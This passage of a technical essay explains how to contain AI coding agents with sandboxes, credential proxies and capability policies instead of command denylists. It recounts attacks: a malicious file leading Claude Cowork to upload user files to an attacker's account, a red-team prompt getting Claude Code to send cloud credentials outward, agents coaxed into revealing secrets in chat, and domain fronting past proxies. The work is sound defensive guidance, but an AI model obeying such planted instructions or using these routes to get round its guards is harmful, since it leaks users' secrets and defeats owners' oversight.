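A guard can make an agent fail many tasks even if it seldom refuses a necessary action. Suppose a task needs 20 actions and the guard wrongly refuses 2% of them, independently of one another. If the agent can't work around a refusal, it completes the task only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Real agents often find another way, so the loss is usually smaller. *Ajar* (2026) also points out that a low rate of wrong refusals can be misleading. It ran 97 harmless tasks with and without various defences and measured how much unnecessary access each defence left open. Two defences left almost the same amount open, but one reduced task completion by 37 percentage points more than the other. Some of the failures therefore result from poor design and add no security, which may also be true of some of CaMeL's losses.

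Guards that are configured inconsistently can also block harmless work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that combined a policy check with a sandbox. After correcting errors in its own model of the sandbox, the paper reported that the system completed 48 of 54 harmless tasks and wrongly refused the other six. Both guards worked as configured, but those six tasks failed because the policy check allowed writing to a temporary folder and the sandbox didn't. An owner who combines guards has to keep their configurations consistent, and an update to any of them can create a new mismatch.

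Automatic set-up reduces this work but introduces errors of its own. AgentWarden couldn't confidently classify about 12% of sessions, and gave the agents in them only read access. This is a sensible default for safety, but it stops an agent from writing even when the user has asked it to. The classifier also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files in a test of 500 tasks.

*Aletheia* (2026) tests for unnecessary permissions by running a coding task in a sandbox, first with all the permissions that a project's rules request and then with individual permissions removed, and comparing the results. If the task still succeeds without a permission, the owner has a reason to withdraw it. The test could also reassure owners that a restriction is harmless before they impose it.

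If either of two permissions is enough for a task, the task will succeed when one is removed but fail when both are, so an owner who tests permissions one at a time should also test the final combination. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so each test needs to be repeated. Testing 20 permissions five times each, plus five runs with nothing removed, takes 105 runs, which is reasonable for a nightly task but excessive for a one-time repair.

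Users can turn off inconvenient restrictions, though no one seems to have published how often they disable agent sandboxes. The closest figure comes from the security company UpGuard (2026), which analysed more than 18,000 agent configuration files from public repositories and reports that one in five developers allowed unrestricted file deletion. These settings control permission prompts, not sandboxes, and an agent allowed to delete freely might still be inside a sandbox that limits the damage. Still, the figure suggests that many people will give up a protection to avoid interruptions, as do Anthropic's figures on "don't ask again".

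Failures of control can also set work back. Karliner notes that OpenAI reported significant engineering costs and research delays after the July incident. He adds that nobody knows what prevention would have cost, so comparing the two can't settle how strict an ordinary company should be. OpenAI was running unusually capable models with reduced safeguards, and a programmer with a small project has much less to lose.

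### The case for lists

Given these drawbacks, a programmer might prefer a list of forbidden commands. A typical list takes only a few minutes to write. It needs no virtual machine or new credentials, and it leaves everything else working. If a rule gets in the way, the programmer can delete it. Chen and Lin attribute the popularity of command lists to this flexibility.

A list of forbidden commands can also stop some harm that a sandbox allows. If an agent has to upload code to a shared repository, its credential for ordinary uploads may also permit forced ones, which can overwrite colleagues' work. At the operating-system level, both are network connections to the same server, so a sandbox that allows one also allows the other. The server could refuse forced uploads, but the programmer may not have permission to change its settings. The programmer can immediately add a deny rule for the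 usual form of the command, which will block an agent that uses that form by default.

Lists can also provide a minimum level of protection when users turn other checks off. *Harness Engineering* recommends keeping some rules active even in a mode that skips approvals. The agent Hermes has twelve such rules. At startup, it fixes the setting that controls whether approvals are skipped, so injected text can't change it later. For network connections, NVIDIA recommends asking the user by default, along with a company-wide denylist that individual users can't override.

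These are good reasons to have a command list, but not to depend on one. A command list is flexible because it permits anything its author didn't think to forbid, which is also why it has gaps. It is quick to write only if its author accepts that it will be incomplete. NVIDIA's recommendation avoids part of this problem because its rules concern network destinations and the default is to ask for approval.

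The argument about accidents is the strongest of the three, because honest mistakes probably involve the common commands that people tend to put on a list of forbidden commands. But if the agent responds to a refusal by trying another command, the list only delays the accident. Explaining in the refusal what the owner wants to protect would probably help, because a well-meaning model could then stop or ask.

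Chen and Lin conclude that a denylist of command text is inadequate as the main protection. They suggest combining lists with a capability-based sandbox and a model that audits commands, but they didn't test the combination. An owner can check whether protection depends too much on a list by imagining the list deleted. If the sandbox and credentials would still prevent every forbidden effect, a gap in the list does no harm, and the list can stay short enough not to interfere with ordinary work.

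Removing capabilities does not prevent harm that an agent can do with rights it needs, such as deleting the project it is repairing. A rule against `rm` is still worth having in that case, but only in addition to a backup of the project.

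## Writing a policy that holds whatever the model decides

To write a policy that holds whatever the model decides, the owner first identifies the effects they want to rule out, then the rights that could cause them. A command list starts instead from the commands that worry its author. After identifying those rights, the owner can withhold or narrow them, put the policy where the agent can't change it, and test it without relying on the model.

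### Name the effects, not the commands

In the test-repair example, the password must not leave the machine, the production database must not lose data, and files outside the project must not change. The owner needs to state these rules exactly enough that someone could check afterwards whether they were broken. "Leaving the machine" should include being sent in the prompt to the company hosting the model and appearing in the agent's own replies. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes tests in which network limits stopped agents from sending credentials out directly, so the testers persuaded the agents to reveal them in the chat, which a rule against uploads would not have covered.

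The wording about files needs an exception, because most test runners write temporary files. The owner could say that no file outside the project may change, except in a temporary folder that no other program reads.

A policy that forbids an effect also covers causes that the owner didn't foresee. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to read the login details for Amazon's cloud and send them to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a defence that checks for departures from the user's wishes would have found none. Limits on access to the file and the network would still have stopped the theft.

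### Trace the rights that could cause each effect

For each effect, the owner asks which rights would be enough for the agent to cause it. To leak the password, the agent needs a way to read it and a way to get it out. NVIDIA's testers found credentials in environment files, Git repositories, the shell's record of past commands and environment variables, so the password file is only one place to look. The agent could also get the password out without using the network, by writing it into a project file that the programmer later publishes.

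The owner should check which rights the agent's processes hold, because some arrive by default. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, automatically gives each group of containers a token for its own control interface. According to Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026), most agents don't need that interface, but an attacker who takes over an agent can use the token to reach other parts of the system. On a laptop, an agent can inherit every environment variable in the terminal that started it.

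Some rights are also broader than they look. Anthropic warns that access to the Docker socket, a local channel for controlling containers, effectively gives a program access to the whole machine. Approving a server can likewise allow more than intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers. Someone showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's account key and get it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the connection because the server was on its approved list. Anthropic now thinks of an approved domain as a "capability grant", which covers every function the agent can reach there.

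### Withhold what the task doesn't need and narrow the rest

The owner then withholds each right the task doesn't need. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding those the task requires, which applies the principle of fail-safe defaults.

The owner can narrow the remaining rights in three ways:

- **By object.** Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak with a proxy that passes requests to its servers only if they carry the token for that session. Claude can still use the service, but not with an attacker's account.
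- **By operation.** Cowork can open a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. The last option stops the agent from removing files, but presumably not from overwriting them with nonsense.
- **By time.** Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving an agent only the tools for its current step. While it adds up a bill, for example, it shouldn't have the tool for sending email.

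Limits on when an agent can use a tool are the easiest of these to overestimate. If an attacker has already changed the text the agent will email, withholding the email tool until the last step only delays the harm.

### Keep the policy where the agent can't write

An agent that can edit its policy, the settings that load the policy, or the software that enforces it can grant itself any right that software can give. NVIDIA therefore advises that only the user should change an agent's configuration files, by hand, and that the agent's software shouldn't offer to make such changes even with the user's approval.

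Claude Code's sandbox follows this advice in part by protecting the product's settings from shell commands. According to Anthropic, the owner can't exempt individual files from this protection, but can remove it entirely by turning off file limits. A downloaded project's settings can't turn off those limits.

Extensions can also bypass a guard. Claude Code lets users install "mods", which can decide whether to approve a tool call. According to Anthropic, on a machine without settings managed by an employer or a company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so an owner who installs one has to trust it as much as the guard itself. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues more generally against putting the final decision in the harness, because developers increasingly build harnesses from parts that users can replace, and software designed to be modified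 can't reliably protect itself from modification.

### Check every route at the point of use

The shell, built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks can each reach the same files. The owner can put all of them inside one boundary or check each request where it would take effect, for example at the database server.

The check should also use facts the agent can't falsify. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the server name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that a program might name an approved server but reach a different one, a trick called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check where the request is going and what it contains.

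How hard a limit is to get around depends on what enforces it. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, March 2026) rates this difficulty from 0 to 4 for each of seven parts of a sandbox, including files, the network and credentials.

| Score | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A command can connect to any server |
| 1 | The process's cooperation | Environment variables direct programs to a proxy, but a program can ignore them |
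| 2 | Separate software that the process can't bypass, though the operator can reconfigure it | All traffic has to pass through a proxy |
| 3 | The kernel, with limits that nobody can loosen during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt |
| 4 | The structure of the system, because the protected thing isn't there | The sandbox has no network device |

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* scores a command denylist 1 under its detailed rules, because an agent can perform the same action with a script or another program. A credential that stays in a proxy outside the sandbox scores 4. The taxonomy doesn't score human approval, because it counts that protection as coming from the person rather than the sandbox.

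The scale's rules cap a sandbox's score at 1 if it has an escape hatch, yet Claude Code's published score for its file and network limits is 3, even though by default it can retry failed commands outside the sandbox. The score may be for a setup in which the owner has turned this off. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, praises the scale but notes that nearly all the scores come from product documentation, not hands-on tests.

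A high score also doesn't show that the owner chose the right limit. Cowork's files leaked through a server that the policy allowed, so enforcing the same policy more strictly would not have prevented the leak.

### Treat a request for more authority as a new grant

An agent will sometimes need a right that the owner didn't expect. The owner should grant it for one object and one operation, with an expiry time, through a system that the agent can't control. For example, if the agent asks to install a missing package, the owner might let it download one version of that package, once, in the next ten minutes.

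NVIDIA opposes saving approvals for later, because an attacker can reuse a permission that the user gave for a good reason. In Claude Code, a user can approve a server permanently, but in auto mode a command can instead include its own list of servers. If the classifier approves the list, the approval applies only to that command and ends when the command finishes.

The person deciding on a request should see the details the guard has parsed from it, such as the package name, version and source. The agent can add a reason, but an attacker may have influenced that text. NVIDIA recommends using automated risk scores only to reduce an agent's authority, so that an agent can't gain permissions by appearing safe.

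The strictest arrangement has no way to grant exceptions during a task. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no program outside could let a command run beyond it. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside because the product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, though the agent's code still runs inside. For a short repair, an owner could reasonably accept no exceptions and start again with a new policy if the task needs more than the first one allows.

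### Replace the model with any program

A policy can be tested by imagining that an arbitrary program with the same rights replaces the model. If that program could cause a forbidden effect, the policy depends on the model's good behaviour. This test is a practical way to apply the formal safety condition, which has no term for the model. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* likewise recommends treating an agent like untrusted code, whether the danger comes from the model, an attacker or a fault in the harness.

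If the policy lets a person grant more rights, the owner should also assume that the person approves every request. If a forbidden effect then becomes possible, only the person's attention prevents it, and the owner can decide whether that is acceptable.

After working through the policy on paper, the owner can write a small hostile program and run it in the agent's place. The program should try to open the password file, connect to the production database by name and by IP address, and create a file outside the project. It should make each attempt from the shell, from a test file and from a child process. The owner also needs to make the same attempts through the agent's built-in tools and MCP servers, since they may be outside the sandbox. A fake password is better than the real one for these tests.

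Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to run the test commands, because commands that the user types directly into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. The owner should repeat the test after updates, since they can change how settings work. Before version 2.1.285, for example, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off.

As Anderson's panel observed, a failed attack doesn't show that a system is secure, so most of the evidence for its security still has to come from the analysis on paper.

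### The test repair in full

Suppose the project's tests need a database and its packages come from a company's private registry that requires a login. The following policy gives the agent what it needs for the repair.

```
machine    a new virtual machine, deleted when the task ends
files      read and write: a copy of the project
           left out: Git history and the environment file
database   a test database inside the virtual machine
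           invented data and a new password
network    model provider: this session's account only
           package registry: only the versions the project lists
           everything else: refuse
secrets    registry and model logins: held by a proxy outside
           production password: not available to the proxy or the agent
output     one patch, for the programmer to review
```

The whole harness runs inside the virtual machine, so its built-in tools have the same limits as its shell commands. The programmer leaves out the Git history because an old version of a file may contain a password that someone later removed. A new environment file gives the tests the login for the disposable database. If the agent empties every table, the programmer can recreate the database in seconds.

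The proxy and the policy are both outside the virtual machine. The agent has no registry login, so it sends an ordinary download request and the proxy adds the login before forwarding it. The login should permit only downloads, since the agent can use it through the proxy without seeing it. Claude Code has a similar feature called masking, which gives commands a placeholder in place of a secret and has its proxy substitute the real value. The owner should list the servers that may receive each secret, because without a list Claude Code substitutes the secret in requests to every approved server.

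The proxy compares each download with the project's lock file, which lists exact package versions. It uses the copy the programmer approved, because the agent can edit the one in the project. NVIDIA also recommends blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses, since installing a package can run code from whoever made it.

For comparison, suppose another programmer runs the agent directly on the laptop with this denylist. `psql` is a client for PostgreSQL databases, and `mv` moves files.

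```
deny  cat *.env
deny  curl *
deny  wget *
deny  psql *
deny  rm *
deny  mv *
```

| Forbidden effect | Denylist | Capability policy |
|---|---|---|
| The password leaves the machine | Not prevented. It works only if the agent uses no other program to read or send the password, including a test. | Prevented if the project copy contains no password, no service the agent can reach supplies one, and the virtual machine's boundary holds. |
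| The production database loses data | Not prevented. It works only if the agent never connects from its own code or with another client. | Prevented if the proxy blocks the database or the database refuses anyone without a login, and no service the agent can reach will change the data for it. |
| Files outside the project change | Not prevented. It works only if the agent never writes to those files with another program. | Prevented if the virtual machine shares no folders with the laptop and its boundary holds. |

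As with any sandbox, the answers for the capability policy apply only until someone runs the repaired code outside the virtual machine. The programmer can postpone this by running the tests in a second one with the same limits.

An arbitrary program in the agent's place could still ruin the project copy, run up a bill with the model provider or put a security flaw in the patch. It could also look for a weakness in the registry, though the proxy lets it request only listed downloads. None of these is on the programmer's list of forbidden effects, but the programmer might add a spending limit after seeing them.

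Suppose the agent finds that the fault is in the shared library. It can change the copy that the package manager installed in the virtual machine, but not the real library. The agent reports what it found, and the programmer can start a separate task with a copy of the library's code. This takes longer than letting the agent edit the library directly, but it prevents the other projects that use the library from changing without anyone knowing.

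A programmer who doesn't want to prepare a virtual machine can get part of this protection from Claude Code's settings. They can block reads outside the working folders, have Claude Code refuse unlisted servers without prompting them, turn off unsandboxed retries, and make Claude Code stop if the sandbox isn't available. The environment file still needs its own rule, and MCP servers and hooks are still outside the sandbox.

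### How this compares with NVIDIA's controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published three controls it considers mandatory for coding agents and six it recommends. The table shows how the test-repair policy applies them.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | In the test-repair policy |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access to arbitrary sites | Mandatory | The proxy allows only the registry and the model provider |
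| Block writing outside the project | Mandatory | The laptop's files aren't in the virtual machine |
| Block writing to configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | The agent's settings are read-only, and the programmer reviews changes to the project's own |
| Block reading outside the project | Recommended | The laptop's files aren't in the virtual machine |
| Put the editor and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | The harness and its tools run inside; the programmer's editor opens only the reviewed patch |
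| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | The virtual machine has its own |
| Ask the user every time an action would break isolation | Recommended | Each extra package needs a new grant |
| Supply secrets without exposing them to the agent | Recommended | The proxy adds the logins |
| Stop code and secrets from building up in the sandbox | Recommended | The programmer deletes the virtual machine after the task |

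The mandatory controls wouldn't be enough in this example. They allow the agent to read the production password, and a network limit doesn't stop the agent from sending it in a prompt to an approved model provider. An owner with secrets on the machine should treat the controls on reading and on secrets as mandatory too.

The policy protects the project's own configuration files less strictly than NVIDIA's guidance recommends. The repair may need to change them, so the programmer accepts the risk and checks the patch. For a task that shouldn't change these files, making them read-only would be better.

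### When the agent has to deploy to production

Suppose the programmer also asks the agent to deploy the repaired program. The agent then needs some way to change production, so the owner can no longer prevent every change there by withholding access.

Keeping the database password from the agent is no longer enough to protect the production data, because the production program has its own database login. If the agent chooses the program's code, it can make the program delete records or send the login to someone else. The agent can therefore do whatever the deployed program can do, even though it never holds the login itself. If the production program uses the same password, that password is no longer protected either. The limit on the laptop's other files still holds.

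The owner can still narrow the new right. Instead of giving the agent a general production login, the owner can let it submit a finished build to a deployment service. The service runs the tests on the build, calculates a short code from its contents and shows the programmer what changed. If the programmer approves, the service deploys only a build with that code, so the agent can't get one build approved and substitute another. The approval works once and expires after ten minutes.

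The production program's account should not have permission to delete whole tables, and any change to the database's structure should need separate approval. But if customers can delete their own records, the program needs permission to delete records, and bad code could then delete every record.

For coding with disposable data, NVIDIA recommends withholding production credentials, restricting the network and recording the session. For changes to production, it recommends access limited to the task, independent checks and human approval of high-impact actions. Del Rosario and colleagues also want the agent to stop for approval before it writes to a production database.

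Approval restores a weaker guarantee, that the agent can't deploy a harmful build unless a person approves it by mistake. Suppose one build in 200 is harmful and reviewers catch 90% of those. Over 200 deployments, the chance that at least one harmful build gets through is about 10%. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the chance would be about 58%. Reviewers may well take more care over a deployment than over another shell command, but the chance of a harmful deployment won't be zero.

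Backups can let the owner rule out the permanent loss of any data saved before the last one, even if a bad deployment deletes the live records. This holds as long as the backup works, keeps earlier versions, and is under an account that neither the agent nor the production program can change. A backup can't undo a leak, so the owner would still have to replace a leaked password.

The owner should also separate repair from deployment. The agent can repair the code under the original policy, with no production access, and a separate process can deploy it. The stronger guarantees then cover the hours of repair work, leaving only the few minutes of deployment under the weaker ones.

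### Where deny rules still belong

A deny rule can make an exception to a broad grant. For example, an owner might let an agent contact every server under a company's domain except the one that accepts public uploads. Claude Code supports this by letting a list of denied domains override a broader list of approved ones. This rule is more reliable than a rule about commands because the proxy checks the destination, regardless of which command the agent uses to reach it.

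Deny rules can also limit what people may approve. NVIDIA recommends four levels of rules:

1. A company-wide denylist blocks access to critical files, and neither users' settings nor their approvals can override it.
2. The agent can read and write freely in its project, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions permit operations that a task needs, such as reading one key.
4. The guard denies everything else unless the user approves it case by case.

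The denylist here protects against a careless approval. If its author forgets a file, the default still blocks access to that file until someone approves a request.

Rules against common commands can catch accidents too. In NVIDIA's view, operating-system limits should make such rules redundant, but the rules may still help if someone misconfigures the sandbox.

The test of imagining a list deleted also works for a single deny rule, which passes if the effect it forbids would still be impossible without it. A rule against `rm` passes in the test-repair policy because the agent has only a copy of the project. A rule against reading an environment file fails if the file is in the project and contains the real password. The owner should then move the password out of the project instead of trying to improve the rule. The exception for the upload server also fails if nothing else prevents a leak,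 in which case the owner should list the servers the agent needs instead of approving the whole domain.

Some rules are most useful as alarms. The test repair doesn't require a connection to the production database, so an attempt to connect means the agent is confused, an attacker has influenced it, or the owner has misunderstood the task. The guard can refuse the connection and notify the programmer. Fake data can serve the same purpose. After the February exercise, staff at Anthropic discussed the malicious prompt on Slack, where some internal agents could read it. They added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

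An alarm helps only if it reaches someone in time. TechRadar criticises the sandbox taxonomy for scoring whether a system keeps good records but not how quickly a person hears about a problem. During a deployment, the guard could withdraw the agent's credential as soon as an alarm goes off and let the programmer investigate afterwards. A false alarm would then delay the release, but a delay is usually easier to fix than a deleted table.
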